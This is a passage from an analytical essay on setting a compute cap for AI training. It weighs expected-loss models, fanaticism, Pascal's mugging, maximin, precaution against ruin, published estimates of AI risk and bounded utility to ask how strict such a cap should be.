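Cutting the cap from 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP removes nine percentage points of AI risk and adds one point of other risk, a net reduction of eight points. The next tenfold cut removes 0.9 points and adds one, so it raises total risk slightly. The total is lowest, at about 1.8%, with a cap of 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A near-zero cap of 10^17 FLOP would bring the total back to 10%, the same as a cap of 10^27.

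The next table shows the cap with the lowest expected loss, including ordinary costs:

| Loss from catastrophe (H) | Best cap if cuts add no risk | If each cut adds 0.001 | If each cut adds 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^25 | 8.7 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3 × 10^21 | 4.3 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| Limit as H grows | 0 | 4.3 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^25 |

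Once cutting compute adds catastrophic risk of its own, the best cap soon levels off as the assumed loss grows, and making the catastrophe a thousand times worse barely changes it. A very large loss is therefore no longer enough by itself to determine the cap, because it counts equally against the danger from training and the danger from the cap.

The limit is proportional to the risk that each tenfold cut adds. If that probability is r, the limit is 4.3 × 10^27 × r FLOP. The limit would equal MIRI's 10^24 FLOP if r were about 1 in 4,300. If r were one in a billion, the limit would be 4.3 × 10^18 FLOP, which a phone could reach in about 50 days. Critics of a near-zero cap therefore need to show that the probability of a cap causing a catastrophe is comparable to the AI risk that the last few cuts would remove, not just that a cap could conceivably cause one.

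Reversibility can be included in r. If people would eventually recover from nine out of ten of the disasters that a cap caused, only the tenth would be a permanent loss, and an r of 0.01 would effectively become 0.001. The limit would then fall from about 4 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^24. A permanent loss that was only half as bad as extinction would count half as much. (These adjustments make sense only for finite losses.)

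The added risk must also rise as the cap gets stricter, or the best cap will again approach zero as H grows. If every treaty added one percentage point of risk, whatever its limit, that point would act like background risk once a treaty was in force. Some of the risk of war may be like this, if countries would quarrel about inspections under any cap. The risk from surveillance probably does rise, since a lower cap would require more intrusive monitoring.

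The result also depends on how the AI risk is distributed across compute levels. If the 10% is spread evenly, each of the ten cuts down to 10^17 removes one percentage point. If each cut adds only 0.1 points of other risk, all ten are worth making once H exceeds about 111, so a near-zero cap is best. If each cut adds more than one point, none is worth making. A cap's own risks can rule out a near-zero cap, but nobody has the numbers needed to determine whether they do.

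### Why catastrophes can't be assessed one at a time

Even a precaution that creates no new danger may be a mistake if it leaves too few resources to deal with other threats. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, consider two catastrophes that are certain to happen unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption, so both together would cut it to a quarter. Society can prevent either one by permanently giving up 35% of its consumption.

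With a relative risk aversion of 2, preventing one catastrophe is worth 40% of consumption. Since it costs only 35%, an ordinary cost-benefit test says to go ahead, and it says the same about the other catastrophe. But preventing both isn't the best choice:

| Policy | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Prevent neither | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | −4.73 |

Preventing both is worth 60% of consumption rather than 80%. Society is poorer after paying to prevent one, so giving up another 35% hurts more. Preventing the second is then worth only 33% of remaining consumption, which is less than it costs.

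The effect can be much stronger. In another of their examples, with relative risk aversion of 3, preventing one catastrophe is worth 60% of consumption and costs 20%. Preventing the other is worth 20% and costs 10%, so it looks worthwhile on its own. But once society has prevented the first, preventing the second adds only 4.3%.

One threat can also make preventing another more valuable. In the example with two halvings, preventing one catastrophe would be worth 33% of consumption if it were the only threat. The other threat raises this to 40%, because a further loss does more harm to a society that already expects to be poor. Other dangers can therefore strengthen the case for a compute cap considered on its own, while making it harder to justify preventing every catastrophe at once.

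Martin and Pindyck model catastrophes that reduce consumption without killing everyone, and their results matter most when precautions cost a large share of the economy. If a cap cost 1% of consumption, it would hardly affect what society could spend on preventing pandemics. They also mention that one policy might help prevent two catastrophes. For example, efforts against nuclear terrorism might also reduce bioterrorism. A compute cap could have the opposite effect if it prevented an AI disaster but left people less able to stop a pandemic, and an analysis of AI alone would leave that out.

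### Maximin

Since the probabilities are so uncertain, regulators may prefer a rule that doesn't use them. One such rule is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) repeats an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely any of these results is and you follow maximin, you choose the second option.

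Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains don't differ hugely, and avoiding the worst case doesn't cause extremely large losses. He says eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He also sees a serious problem if a precaution creates new risks of unknown probability. An earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), concludes that the rule is generally bad for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, although it can be attractive under certain conditions.

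He doesn't reject precaution, however. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when a catastrophe is a genuine possibility, its probability is unknown, and it would be imprudent to wait for more information. AI is one of his examples. He can accept it if people end up taking too many precautions.

Maximin favours a strict cap if the worst outcome under it is a poorer world and the worst outcome under a looser cap is extinction. But if a war over enforcing the strict cap could also end humanity, the worst outcomes are the same and maximin ranks the two caps equally. This holds even if one route to extinction is a thousand times more likely than the other, because probabilities don't affect the ranking. Maximin also ranks caps of 10^24 and 10^25 equally if a model trained at either level could kill everyone.

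### Avoiding ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a stricter approach to what they call ruin, a loss from which a system can never recover. They argue that permanent harm to everyone is infinite, so no finite benefit can compensate for even a tiny chance of it. They would therefore require anyone who proposes an action that might cause global ruin to show that it is safe. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for risks that stay local, including those of small-scale nuclear power.

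They also argue that small risks of ruin accumulate. Someone who takes a 1-in-10,000 risk of ruin once will probably be fine, but the chance of ruin is 63% after 10,000 such risks and over 99% after 50,000. If every large training run carries a small chance of extinction, developers can't keep training larger models forever without disaster.

But the same arithmetic applies to any other danger that a cap leaves in place. At Stern's extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction within 5,000 years is 99.3%. If only advanced AI could remove that risk, a permanent ban would also end in near-certain ruin. The argument from ruin requires the benefit of allowing AI to be finite, but in this case the benefit would include avoiding an infinite loss.

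Taleb and colleagues discuss a similar objection from supporters of genetically modified crops, who warn of famine without them. They call this argument deceitful and compare it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They argue that hunger results mainly from bad economic and agricultural policies, and that the United States could feed two-thirds of a billion people with the corn it turns into fuel. Their reply is reasonable if hunger has other remedies and wouldn't wipe out humanity. It would not address the fear of a pandemic that could kill everyone and that only advanced AI could stop, though nobody knows whether such a pandemic is possible.

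They also warn that, even if a threat of ruin is real, adding something new to the world to prevent it may create new systemic risks, and that it is often wiser just to remove the activity that causes the threat. Stopping a few companies from training enormous models fits that advice fairly well, but a permanent worldwide inspection system does not, and a lower cap requires a larger system. Inspectors could enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP by concentrating on big data centres, but at 10^17 they would have to monitor people's phones.

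## Fanaticism: whether tiny probabilities should decide the cap

The argument for a near-zero cap is supposed to work however unlikely an AI catastrophe is. It relies on a principle that philosophers call fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines the principle for gains, as the claim that for any finite gain and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite gain that would be better to have at that probability than the smaller gain for certain.

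Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, adds a matching version for losses, called negative fanaticism. This is the view that for any finite loss and any probability above zero, some larger finite loss is so bad that people should accept the smaller loss for certain rather than run that risk of the larger one. The argument for a near-zero cap needs this version. The certain loss is what people give up when they lower the cap, and the larger loss is the catastrophe.

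Worrying about unlikely disasters isn't fanatical in itself. Russell describes a woman with a slight cough, probably from an allergy, who skips her mother's birthday party in case she gives her grandfather COVID-19. She is weighing a particular loss against a particular probability, and she could reasonably go if the chance of COVID were one in a trillion. A fanatic would insist that even at those odds, some finite harm, perhaps to a large enough number of people, would be bad enough to keep her at home.

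### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay him by magic the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will do this at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet contains 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. The forum post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* quotes the exchange in which the mugger points out that 10 quadrillion extra happy days would make this a fair bet, and then offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal now expects to gain 100 happy days in return for the one he gives up, and he hands over the wallet.

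The mugger wins because he names the reward after hearing the probability. If Pascal had said 1 in 10^100, the mugger could have offered 10^102 days. Someone arguing for a near-zero cap can do the same by raising the supposed loss whenever a critic lowers the probability.

Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less believable. Earlier in the dialogue he makes this point about money, doubting that the mugger even has 20,000 livres. But this defence works only if the probability falls faster than the reward grows. If doubling the promise cuts its probability by less than half, larger promises are worth more, and the mugger eventually wins. Weitzman's fat tails pose the same problem. In a sequel, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) has a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility.

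Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, describes a mugger who is harder to dismiss than a stranger claiming magical powers. This mugger asks for a pint of beer and appeals only to the future of humanity, which could plausibly be enormous and which everyday actions have some minuscule chance of affecting.

### A long chain of small trades

Handing over the wallet seems foolish, but it is surprisingly hard to find a principle that lets Pascal refuse. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that God offers a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. That seems an excellent trade. He goes on offering trades that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999:

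| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

Each trade looks better than the last, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory about how to value risky options has to do one of three things:

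- **Accept fanaticism.** The final ticket really is better than a year of life for certain. (They call this "recklessness".)
- **Refuse some very favourable trades.** At some point, a slightly lower chance of success isn't worth taking for any increase in the payoff, however large. They call this timidity.
- **Give up transitivity.** This is the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

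The argument doesn't depend on the particular numbers. As long as some increase in the payoff can always make up for a small enough fall in the probability, the devil can get from certainty to any probability above zero in a finite number of trades.

For people who rank options by expected value, the choice depends on whether value has a limit. If it has none, then for any probability p, however small, a chance p of a payoff more than 1/p times as good as a sure thing beats the sure thing. This implication is called fanaticism. If utility is bounded, some payoff is so close to the limit that no larger payoff justifies even a slightly lower chance.

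Giving up transitivity could leave anyone negotiating a cap with no best one to choose. They might find 10^23 FLOP better than 10^24, 10^22 better than 10^23, and so on down, yet find 10^24 better than the lowest cap.

A similar chain works for losses, with years of suffering in place of years of happy life. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is, if anything, harder to defend for losses, because extra years of a bad life don't seem to matter less as they accumulate.

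### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it, though most philosophers who discuss it think a good theory should avoid such an absurd result. He distrusts the intuition against it because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

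Wilkinson also answers the philosopher Bradley Monton, who objects that people live only once, so they can't make enough bets for very unlikely ones to succeed. He replies that so many people make moral decisions that, if they all maximise expected value, even very unlikely gambles will sometimes succeed. This reply is less convincing for a compute cap, since the world might set only one, and extinction would prevent any further bets.

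His first argument for fanaticism is a version of the devil's chain, and he concedes that some readers will simply refuse one of the trades. His next argument has two premises:

1. If one option is at least as good as another, this stays true when we multiply the value of every outcome by the same positive number.
2. A minute change in probability shouldn't matter more than an astronomical change in what is at stake.

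Suppose someone rejects fanaticism and would rather save 1,000 lives for certain than have a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number, however large. They might still give up saving one life for certain for a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 billion. But if we multiply both sides by 1,000, they prefer saving 1,000 lives for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 trillion. This reversal violates the first premise, and Wilkinson finds it unreasonable if every life matters as much as the last.

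Alternatively, they might refuse the gamble no matter how little they had to give up for it. Then there must be two almost identical probabilities, somewhere between one in a million and certainty, where no benefit at the lower probability, however large, is better than the slightest benefit at the higher one. For example, they might have to say that a 50% chance of saving a trillion lives is no better than a 50.0001% chance of curing one headache.

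Wilkinson's favourite argument concerns ancient history, and he calls it the Indology objection. It also rests on a few premises that most people would accept:

1. An option is better if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every possible level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. This is known as stochastic dominance.
2. Adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome doesn't change which option is better.
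3. If you know that you would reach the same verdict whatever you learned, you should accept that verdict now.

Suppose someone prefers saving one life for certain to a 1% chance of saving many lives, no matter how many. They care about the total value of everything that ever happens, including events in the Bronze Age Indus Valley, which historians know fairly little about. If their uncertainty about the value of those events has a fat enough tail, saving one life barely changes the chance that the total will reach any given level, and the gamble can change it more.

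For example, suppose the uncertainty follows a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom and a scale of 100 lives. The total has a 50% chance of reaching its central value. Saving one life for certain raises this chance to 50.3%, while a 1% chance of saving a vast number raises it to 50.5%. The gamble is also at least as likely to reach any other total, if the number is large enough. By stochastic dominance, this person should therefore take the gamble.

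But they could also spend years studying the Indus Valley until they knew exactly how much value its history contained. Whatever they found, by the second premise they would go back to preferring the one certain life. So they have to choose the gamble now even though they already know that they would reject it after the research, which the third premise rules out. A fanatic doesn't have this problem, because a fanatic prefers the gamble both before and after the research.

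### Russell's replies

Russell shows that fanatics have the same problem elsewhere. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. Two happy lives are created if this takes one toss, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected number, so the expected number is infinite, although every actual result is finite. Fanaticism implies that some gambles of this sort are better than any result they could produce.

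Now imagine two separate games of this kind, the second with slightly better prizes. Stochastic dominance implies that the second game is better. But once someone learns the second game's result, they have only a finite number of lives, and the first game, whose result they still don't know, is better than that. They know in advance that this will be true whatever the result is. Wilkinson's third premise then implies that the second game isn't better, which is a contradiction. So stochastic dominance and the third premise together imply that fanaticism is false, and nobody can use them both to prove that it is true.

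Beckstead and Thomas make a related argument that timid people must let events in distant galaxies influence their choices, even when those choices can't affect the galaxies. A natural way to defend this argument is to assume separability, the principle that such events should never influence a choice. Russell shows that separability also conflicts with stochastic dominance if the number of happy lives is all that matters.

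Call the original St Petersburg game W. Games X and Y each have the same probabilities as W but produce one life fewer in every case, so each is worse than W. We can link their results by tossing an extra coin. The table shows the results if the coin lands heads, and if it lands tails, X and Y swap results.

| First heads on toss | W | X | Y | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
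| 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 |

Suppose W determines both how many people live nearby and how many live in a distant galaxy. Replacing the nearby W with X should make things worse, and so should replacing the distant W with Y. But X and Y together always produce twice as many lives as W, so the two changes leave the total number of lives the same.

Russell can rescue versions of both arguments for fanaticism by weakening their principles, for example by applying separability only to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. But it is hard to see why distant galaxies should be irrelevant to those gambles but relevant to others. He is unsure whether fanaticism is true, and thinks every consistent view is strange.

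Remaining undecided about fanaticism may not avoid its conclusions. One popular approach to uncertainty about ethics treats rival theories like possible outcomes and maximises expected utility across them. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, on this approach, anyone who thinks fanaticism has any chance of being true must act like a fanatic, which they consider a serious problem for the approach. Because the philosophy is so unsettled, a case for a compute cap will be much stronger if it doesn't depend on fanaticism.

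### Estimates of the risk from AI

Some of the people most worried about AI have deliberately avoided arguing from tiny probabilities. *People neglect small probability events*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes an interview between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). GiveWell had heard people argue that the institute's work was worthwhile even with an infinitesimal chance of success, and rejected this as a Pascal's mugging. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky says he keeps telling the institute's people never to answer "AI risks are small" by saying that small probabilities still matter. He thinks this sounds like an attempt to shut down debate about the probability, and like something people say when their argument is weak. He answers instead that the existential risk from AI is not under 5%.

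Several published estimates are of a similar size. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite three:

- In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that AI will destroy humanity's long-term potential within a century at 10%. He gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2120 and a 20% chance of causing such a disaster if it did.
- In 2022 Joseph Carlsmith put the risk at over 10% by 2070, up from his estimate of about 5% a year earlier.
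- In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or humanity's "permanent and severe disempowerment".

All three predate the release of ChatGPT, so they don't account for anything AI developers have done since. They also cover different periods and slightly different disasters. The survey's median doesn't show how widely the researchers disagreed.

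There are good reasons to distrust such numbers. No AI catastrophe has happened, so forecasters have no past frequency to start from. A commenter on LessWrong adds that a betting market on extinction couldn't work, because one side would never get paid. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that in an earlier survey, machine-learning researchers gave implausibly different answers when the questions changed only slightly. Even short-range forecasts of AI progress can be badly wrong. In August 2021, forecasters predicted how well AI systems would do on four benchmarks by June 2022. On two of them, the result fell outside the range the forecasters had considered 90% likely.

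Shulman and Thornley reply that near misses, statistical models and trends in technology can still guide an estimate, and that often the risk only has to exceed some low value. In the two-cap example, the deaths of people now alive, at Weitzman's rough value of a life, were enough to make the stricter cap worth its extra cost if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 1,000. If the true risk were 0.5%, a tenth of the survey's median, the stricter cap would break even by removing a fifth of it. Refusing to use any estimate doesn't avoid the decision, since governments that set no cap are also acting on a view about the risk.

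A risk of a few per cent can therefore justify some cap without fanaticism, although someone still has to estimate how much of the risk a particular cap would remove. Shulman and Thornley object to a more ambitious argument, which treats the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss. They say it "overshoots" because, given other plausible claims, it implies that governments should impose extreme burdens on people today for minuscule reductions in risk.

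### The last few cuts

Even if the total risk is a few per cent, lowering a cap that is already strict may remove very little of it. In the illustrative model, whose numbers are invented, a cap of C FLOP leaves a C/10^28 chance of catastrophe, and each tenfold cut costs one unit:

| Cut in the cap, in FLOP | Probability removed | Loss needed to justify the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 to 10^26 | 9 in 100 | 11 units |
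| 10^24 to 10^23 | 9 in 100,000 | 11,000 units |
| 10^21 to 10^20 | 9 in 100 million | 11 million units |
| 10^18 to 10^17 | 9 in 100 billion | 11 billion units |

On the earlier figures, the deaths of everyone alive would be a loss of 12,000 to 80,000 units. That is enough to justify the cut from 10^24 to 10^23, even for someone who cares nothing about future generations. Justifying the cut from 10^21 to 10^20 requires a loss about 140 times the higher figure. Counting 140 future generations the size of the present one, or roughly 10,000 years of human history, would give a loss that large. Justifying the cut from 10^18 to 10^17 requires counting about 10 million years.

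These are still finite claims about the future that people can dispute. For instance, if the extinction risk from other causes is 0.1% a year, a constant population can expect only about 1,000 more years, which isn't enough to justify the cut to 10^20. But no such estimate can support the claim that the next cut is always worthwhile, however low the cap already is, so that claim requires negative fanaticism.

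A probability of 9 in 100 million is sometimes worth acting on. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, Americans have about a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying in a car accident over a decade, so 9 in 100 million is about eight hours' worth of that risk. People wear seat belts because they face the risk every day and it adds up. The risk removed by the last few cuts doesn't add up in the same way, because in the model all the possible cuts below 10^21 FLOP together remove less than 1 in 10 million.

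Opponents of fanaticism may have to accept some of these cuts anyway. Wilkinson cites an argument by Tarsney that people's uncertainty about the rest of the universe, such as how many planets are inhabited, works like their uncertainty about the Indus Valley. Stochastic dominance would then favour many long shots with a probability of at least one in a billion, and perhaps much lower. The cut from 10^21 to 10^20 has a probability of success well above that, so stochastic dominance might favour it if enough depended on humanity's survival.

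Ordinary reasoning could also support a near-zero cap if we spread the 10% evenly over the ten cuts down to 10^17, as in the earlier variant of the model. But anyone defending the cap this way would have to argue for a 1% chance that the danger threshold lies between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP, and a phone could perform 10^18 operations in about 12 days.

Errors in the estimates matter far more for the last cuts than for the first. If the 5% figure is ten times too high, the risk is still serious, but for the last cuts, nobody can tell a probability of 9 in 100 million from one of 9 in 10 billion, or from zero. A fanatic also has to count equally small risks from the cap itself. If enforcing 10^20 FLOP instead of 10^21 took extra surveillance that had a 1-in-10-million chance of creating a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction, the cut would add slightly more risk than it removed.

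## Bounded utility

Utility is bounded if the value of every outcome lies between two finite limits. This limits how large a reward Pascal's mugger can promise and how large a loss an advocate of a near-zero cap can claim, as measured in utility.

The mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested a limit of this kind in 1728 to explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play the St Petersburg game. In his version, the prize is one coin if the first toss lands heads, and it doubles with each extra toss needed to get heads. The expected winnings are infinite, but the player has a 75% chance of winning at most two coins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Cramer thought a sensible person would value 20 million coins no more than 10 million. If nothing above 2^24 coins (about 17 million) adds any value, the game is worth 13 coins, and doubling the limit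 adds only half a coin. Although the exact limit hardly matters in this game, it matters a great deal for a compute cap.

### Menger's bigger prizes

Cramer also suggested, less drastically, that extra money is always worth something, but less and less. If utility is the square root of the winnings, the game is worth about 2.9 guaranteed coins. Daniel Bernoulli used the logarithm in 1738, with a similar result. Neither function has an upper limit, so bigger prizes bring the paradox back, as the mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934.

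The economist Kenneth Arrow later gave a clear statement of the construction, which Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, quotes. If utility rises without limit, then for every whole number n there is a prize with a utility of 2^n. Offer that prize if the first heads comes on toss n. Since the chance of this is 1/2^n, every possible result adds exactly 1 to the expected utility, and the total is infinite. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry works this out for someone whose utility is the logarithm (to base 10) of the prize:

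| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize | Utility | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $100 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $10,000 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $100 million | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $10^16 | 16 | 1 |

Losses work the same way. With a relative risk aversion of 2, utility is −1/C, where C is consumption. Suppose society tosses a coin until it lands heads, and every toss halves consumption. The possible utilities are −2, −4, −8 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the expected loss is infinite even though consumption never reaches zero.

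The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is lying, because no bank has unlimited money. But the offer still has infinite expected utility for anyone who thinks there is even a tiny chance it is genuine, since any positive probability times infinity is infinity. The prizes also don't have to be money. The game theorist Robert Aumann suggested religious or aesthetic experiences, and it isn't obvious that a thousandth day in heaven would be worth less than the first.

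Peters thinks that Menger made a mistake. He accepts that the prizes have infinite expected utility but denies that a player with logarithmic utility would therefore pay any price. Under Bernoulli's original test, which sets the utility of the prizes against the utility lost in buying the ticket, handing over one's entire wealth is an infinite loss, and it outweighs the infinite gain if the number of tosses has any limit. (In the game that Menger actually described, even the worst result pays more than six times the player's wealth, so spending everything on a ticket would be quite safe.)

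This objection doesn't help much with the compute cap, because it relies on the fact that paying for the ticket can itself be infinitely bad. If a cap causes only a finite loss of utility, an infinite expected loss without one still outweighs it. Peters would replace expected utility with the average growth rate of a player's wealth over many repetitions. But extinction can't be repeated, and he admits that mathematics is of little help with a gamble that comes only once.

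### Whether rationality requires a bound

Arrow concluded that a rational person's utility must be bounded. The usual argument relies on the continuity axiom, which says that if B is better than A and worse than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. An infinitely valuable C would violate this axiom, because any chance of getting C would be better than B.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry concludes from this that utility is bounded, but the argument rules out only outcomes of infinite value, not an endless series of larger and larger finite ones. The axioms imply a bound only if they also cover gambles like Menger's, which have infinite value even though each prize is finite. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn 1975) gives axioms that allow unbounded utility as long as every gamble considered has finite expected utility. The LessWrong post *Utility need not be bounded*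 attributes the bound to how the standard axioms treat infinite games and proposes changing those axioms.

*Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* (2014) presents a choice between excluding gambles with infinite expected utility, including some fat-tailed ones that are popular in climate models, and bounding the utility function. Excluding the gambles is awkward here because people disagree about whether the losses have such a tail. But the axioms only show that someone who thinks a catastrophe's badness has no limit can't use expected utility to rank every possible gamble. They don't prove that the badness has a limit.

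A lower limit on utility is often enough to keep expected utility finite, even without an upper limit. Millner reports Arrow's 1974 result that if utility rises with consumption, has diminishing returns and has a lower limit, then expected utility is finite for every gamble with a finite expected payoff. The lower limit stops disasters from adding up to an infinite loss. Diminishing returns stop gains from adding up to an infinite benefit, because the utility curve never rises above its tangent line.

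Limiting the utility that a catastrophe can destroy doesn't make Weitzman's price of a sure unit of future consumption finite, because the price depends on the slope of the utility curve rather than its height. With a relative risk aversion of 0.5, for instance, the total loss is limited but the slope at zero consumption is infinite. The price is guaranteed to be finite only if the slope at zero is also finite, and in Weitzman's standard utility function that slope is infinite for every positive value of relative risk aversion.

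### A utility function that stays finite at zero

Millner suggests replacing that function with one called harmonic absolute risk aversion (HARA), which is common in finance:

U(C) = ζ (ν + C/η)^(1−η)

Here ν (nu) is a positive number. The constant ζ (zeta) sets the scale and has to be negative when η is above 1, or utility would fall as people got richer. (Millner's printed condition gives it the opposite sign, but ζ cancels out of the price.)

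If ν is zero, this is Weitzman's standard function apart from the scale. A positive ν works like a small amount of consumption that nobody can ever lose. C can fall to zero, but the quantity in brackets can't, so both utility and its slope stay finite. Relative risk aversion is

C / (ν + C/η)

which approaches η for rich people and zero for people with almost nothing. The dismal theorem requires relative risk aversion to stay above zero as consumption disappears, so it no longer applies.

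Millner calculated the price of a sure future unit with η = 4 and no discounting. For consumption growth he used the Cauchy distribution, which is the Student-t with one degree of freedom and has extremely fat tails. The price falls by a factor of about 10^8 as ν rises from 0.001 to 1. It hardly changes after that, so Millner suggests using a ν above 1.

The middle column below shows why. The last column shows how bad it would be to lose everything, in multiples of today's consumption. Both are calculated from his formula.

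| ν | Most that an extra unit can be worth | Loss from falling to zero consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4 billion | 5.3 million |
| 0.01 | 460,000 | 6,100 |
| 0.1 | 150 | 20 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

The last column is a serious problem for Millner's suggestion. If ν is 1, people would accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing everything in return for about 0.16% more consumption, which is far too little if zero consumption means death. Weitzman's rough value for an individual life, 100 times yearly consumption, implies a ν of about 0.05, but at that level an extra unit can still be worth more than a thousand, so the price is stable only when death hardly matters. Millner doesn't claim to have found the right ν, and says that anyone who uses the function has to justify their choice.

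### Which probabilities can be ignored

Millner has a better argument, which works for any positive ν. It relies on a theorem from Graciela Chichilnisky's *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (2000). If utility is bounded and someone strictly prefers option X to option Y, then there is a positive probability ε such that they still prefer X after any change to the outcomes of X and Y on events with a total probability below ε.

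If utility is bounded, a sufficiently improbable event can't change which of two options has the higher expected utility. Suppose option X's expected utility exceeds option Y's by d, and the best and worst possible utilities differ by B. Changing what happens in an event of probability p can lower X's expected utility by at most pB and raise Y's by at most pB, so X stays ahead if p is less than d/(2B). For example, if utilities run from 0 to 10,000 and X is better by 2, an event with a probability below 1 in 10,000 can't change the ranking.

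Millner concludes that if utility is bounded, the dismal theorem doesn't matter for choosing policies, even if the bound is enormous. The tail may still give every policy a hugely negative expected utility, but its most remote part can't determine which policy is best.

Millner finds this result reassuring, but Chichilnisky herself sees it as a defect. She objects that expected utility ignores rare events "no matter how catastrophic" and proposes an alternative that adds a separate term for catastrophes.

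Weitzman would not have been reassured either, since he thought arbitrary cut-offs only hide the problem. His own λ also acts as a bound, and he thought even the most careful estimate could be accurate only to within a factor of about ten. He also noted that for any fixed λ, enough observations bring the price of a sure future unit close to its true value, however fat the tail was at the start. But if the evidence stays the same, raising λ pushes the price back up. An analyst can therefore safely ignore the far tail only when there is a lot of evidence relative to λ.

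### How the bound affects the cap

The illustrative model shows that Millner and Weitzman are both right. Its numbers are invented. The chance of catastrophe is proportional to the cap, and each tenfold cut in the cap costs one unit. Suppose that the loss from an AI catastrophe, H, equals the bound, which is the largest loss the scale allows. The negotiators are comparing a cap of 10^24 FLOP with a near-zero cap of 10^17, and they worry that the model may omit some danger from runs of up to 10^24.

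| Bound (H) | Expected loss at 10^24 | Expected loss at 10^17 | Missed danger that would change the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.01 | 10 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 10 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 10 | 0.06% |
| 60,000 | 9 | 10 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 100,000 | 13 | 10 | none needed |

In every row where a cap of 10^24 is better, there is some probability that the negotiators can safely ignore, as Chichilnisky's theorem guarantees. This probability shrinks as the bound rises, and once the bound passes 70,000, the near-zero cap is better even if the model leaves nothing out. Earlier estimates put the loss from the deaths of everyone alive at either 12,000 or 80,000 units, depending on the value of a life. The 10^24 cap is better on the lower estimate, and the near-zero cap is better on the higher one. The two estimates differ by less than a factor of ten, which was the best precision Weitzman thought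 anyone could hope for.

If the negotiators can choose any cap, the best one is still 4.3 × 10^27 / H FLOP, so raising the bound tenfold lowers the best cap tenfold. The best cap is above zero for every finite bound, so bounding utility defeats the argument that the cap should always be lower. But any cap above zero, however strict, could still be the best one if the bound is high enough.

Setting the bound H too low raises expected loss more than setting it too high by the same factor. If the negotiators set H ten times too low, the cap is ten times too loose, and their expected loss is 2.9 units higher than it needs to be. If they set it ten times too high, the extra loss is only 0.6 units. For errors of a factor of 100, the figures are about 41 and 1.6. This holds whatever the correct bound is, so in this model someone who is unsure should choose a figure towards the high end. The advantage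 of erring on the strict side would shrink or disappear if strict caps created catastrophic risks of their own.

### Deaths near the bound

A bounded utility scale has to flatten out as it approaches its limit. This is plausible for money, since a person with 10 million coins can already buy nearly everything they want, but harder to defend for deaths.

Take an invented scale on which the loss from n deaths is

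B × (1 − e^(−n / 1 billion))

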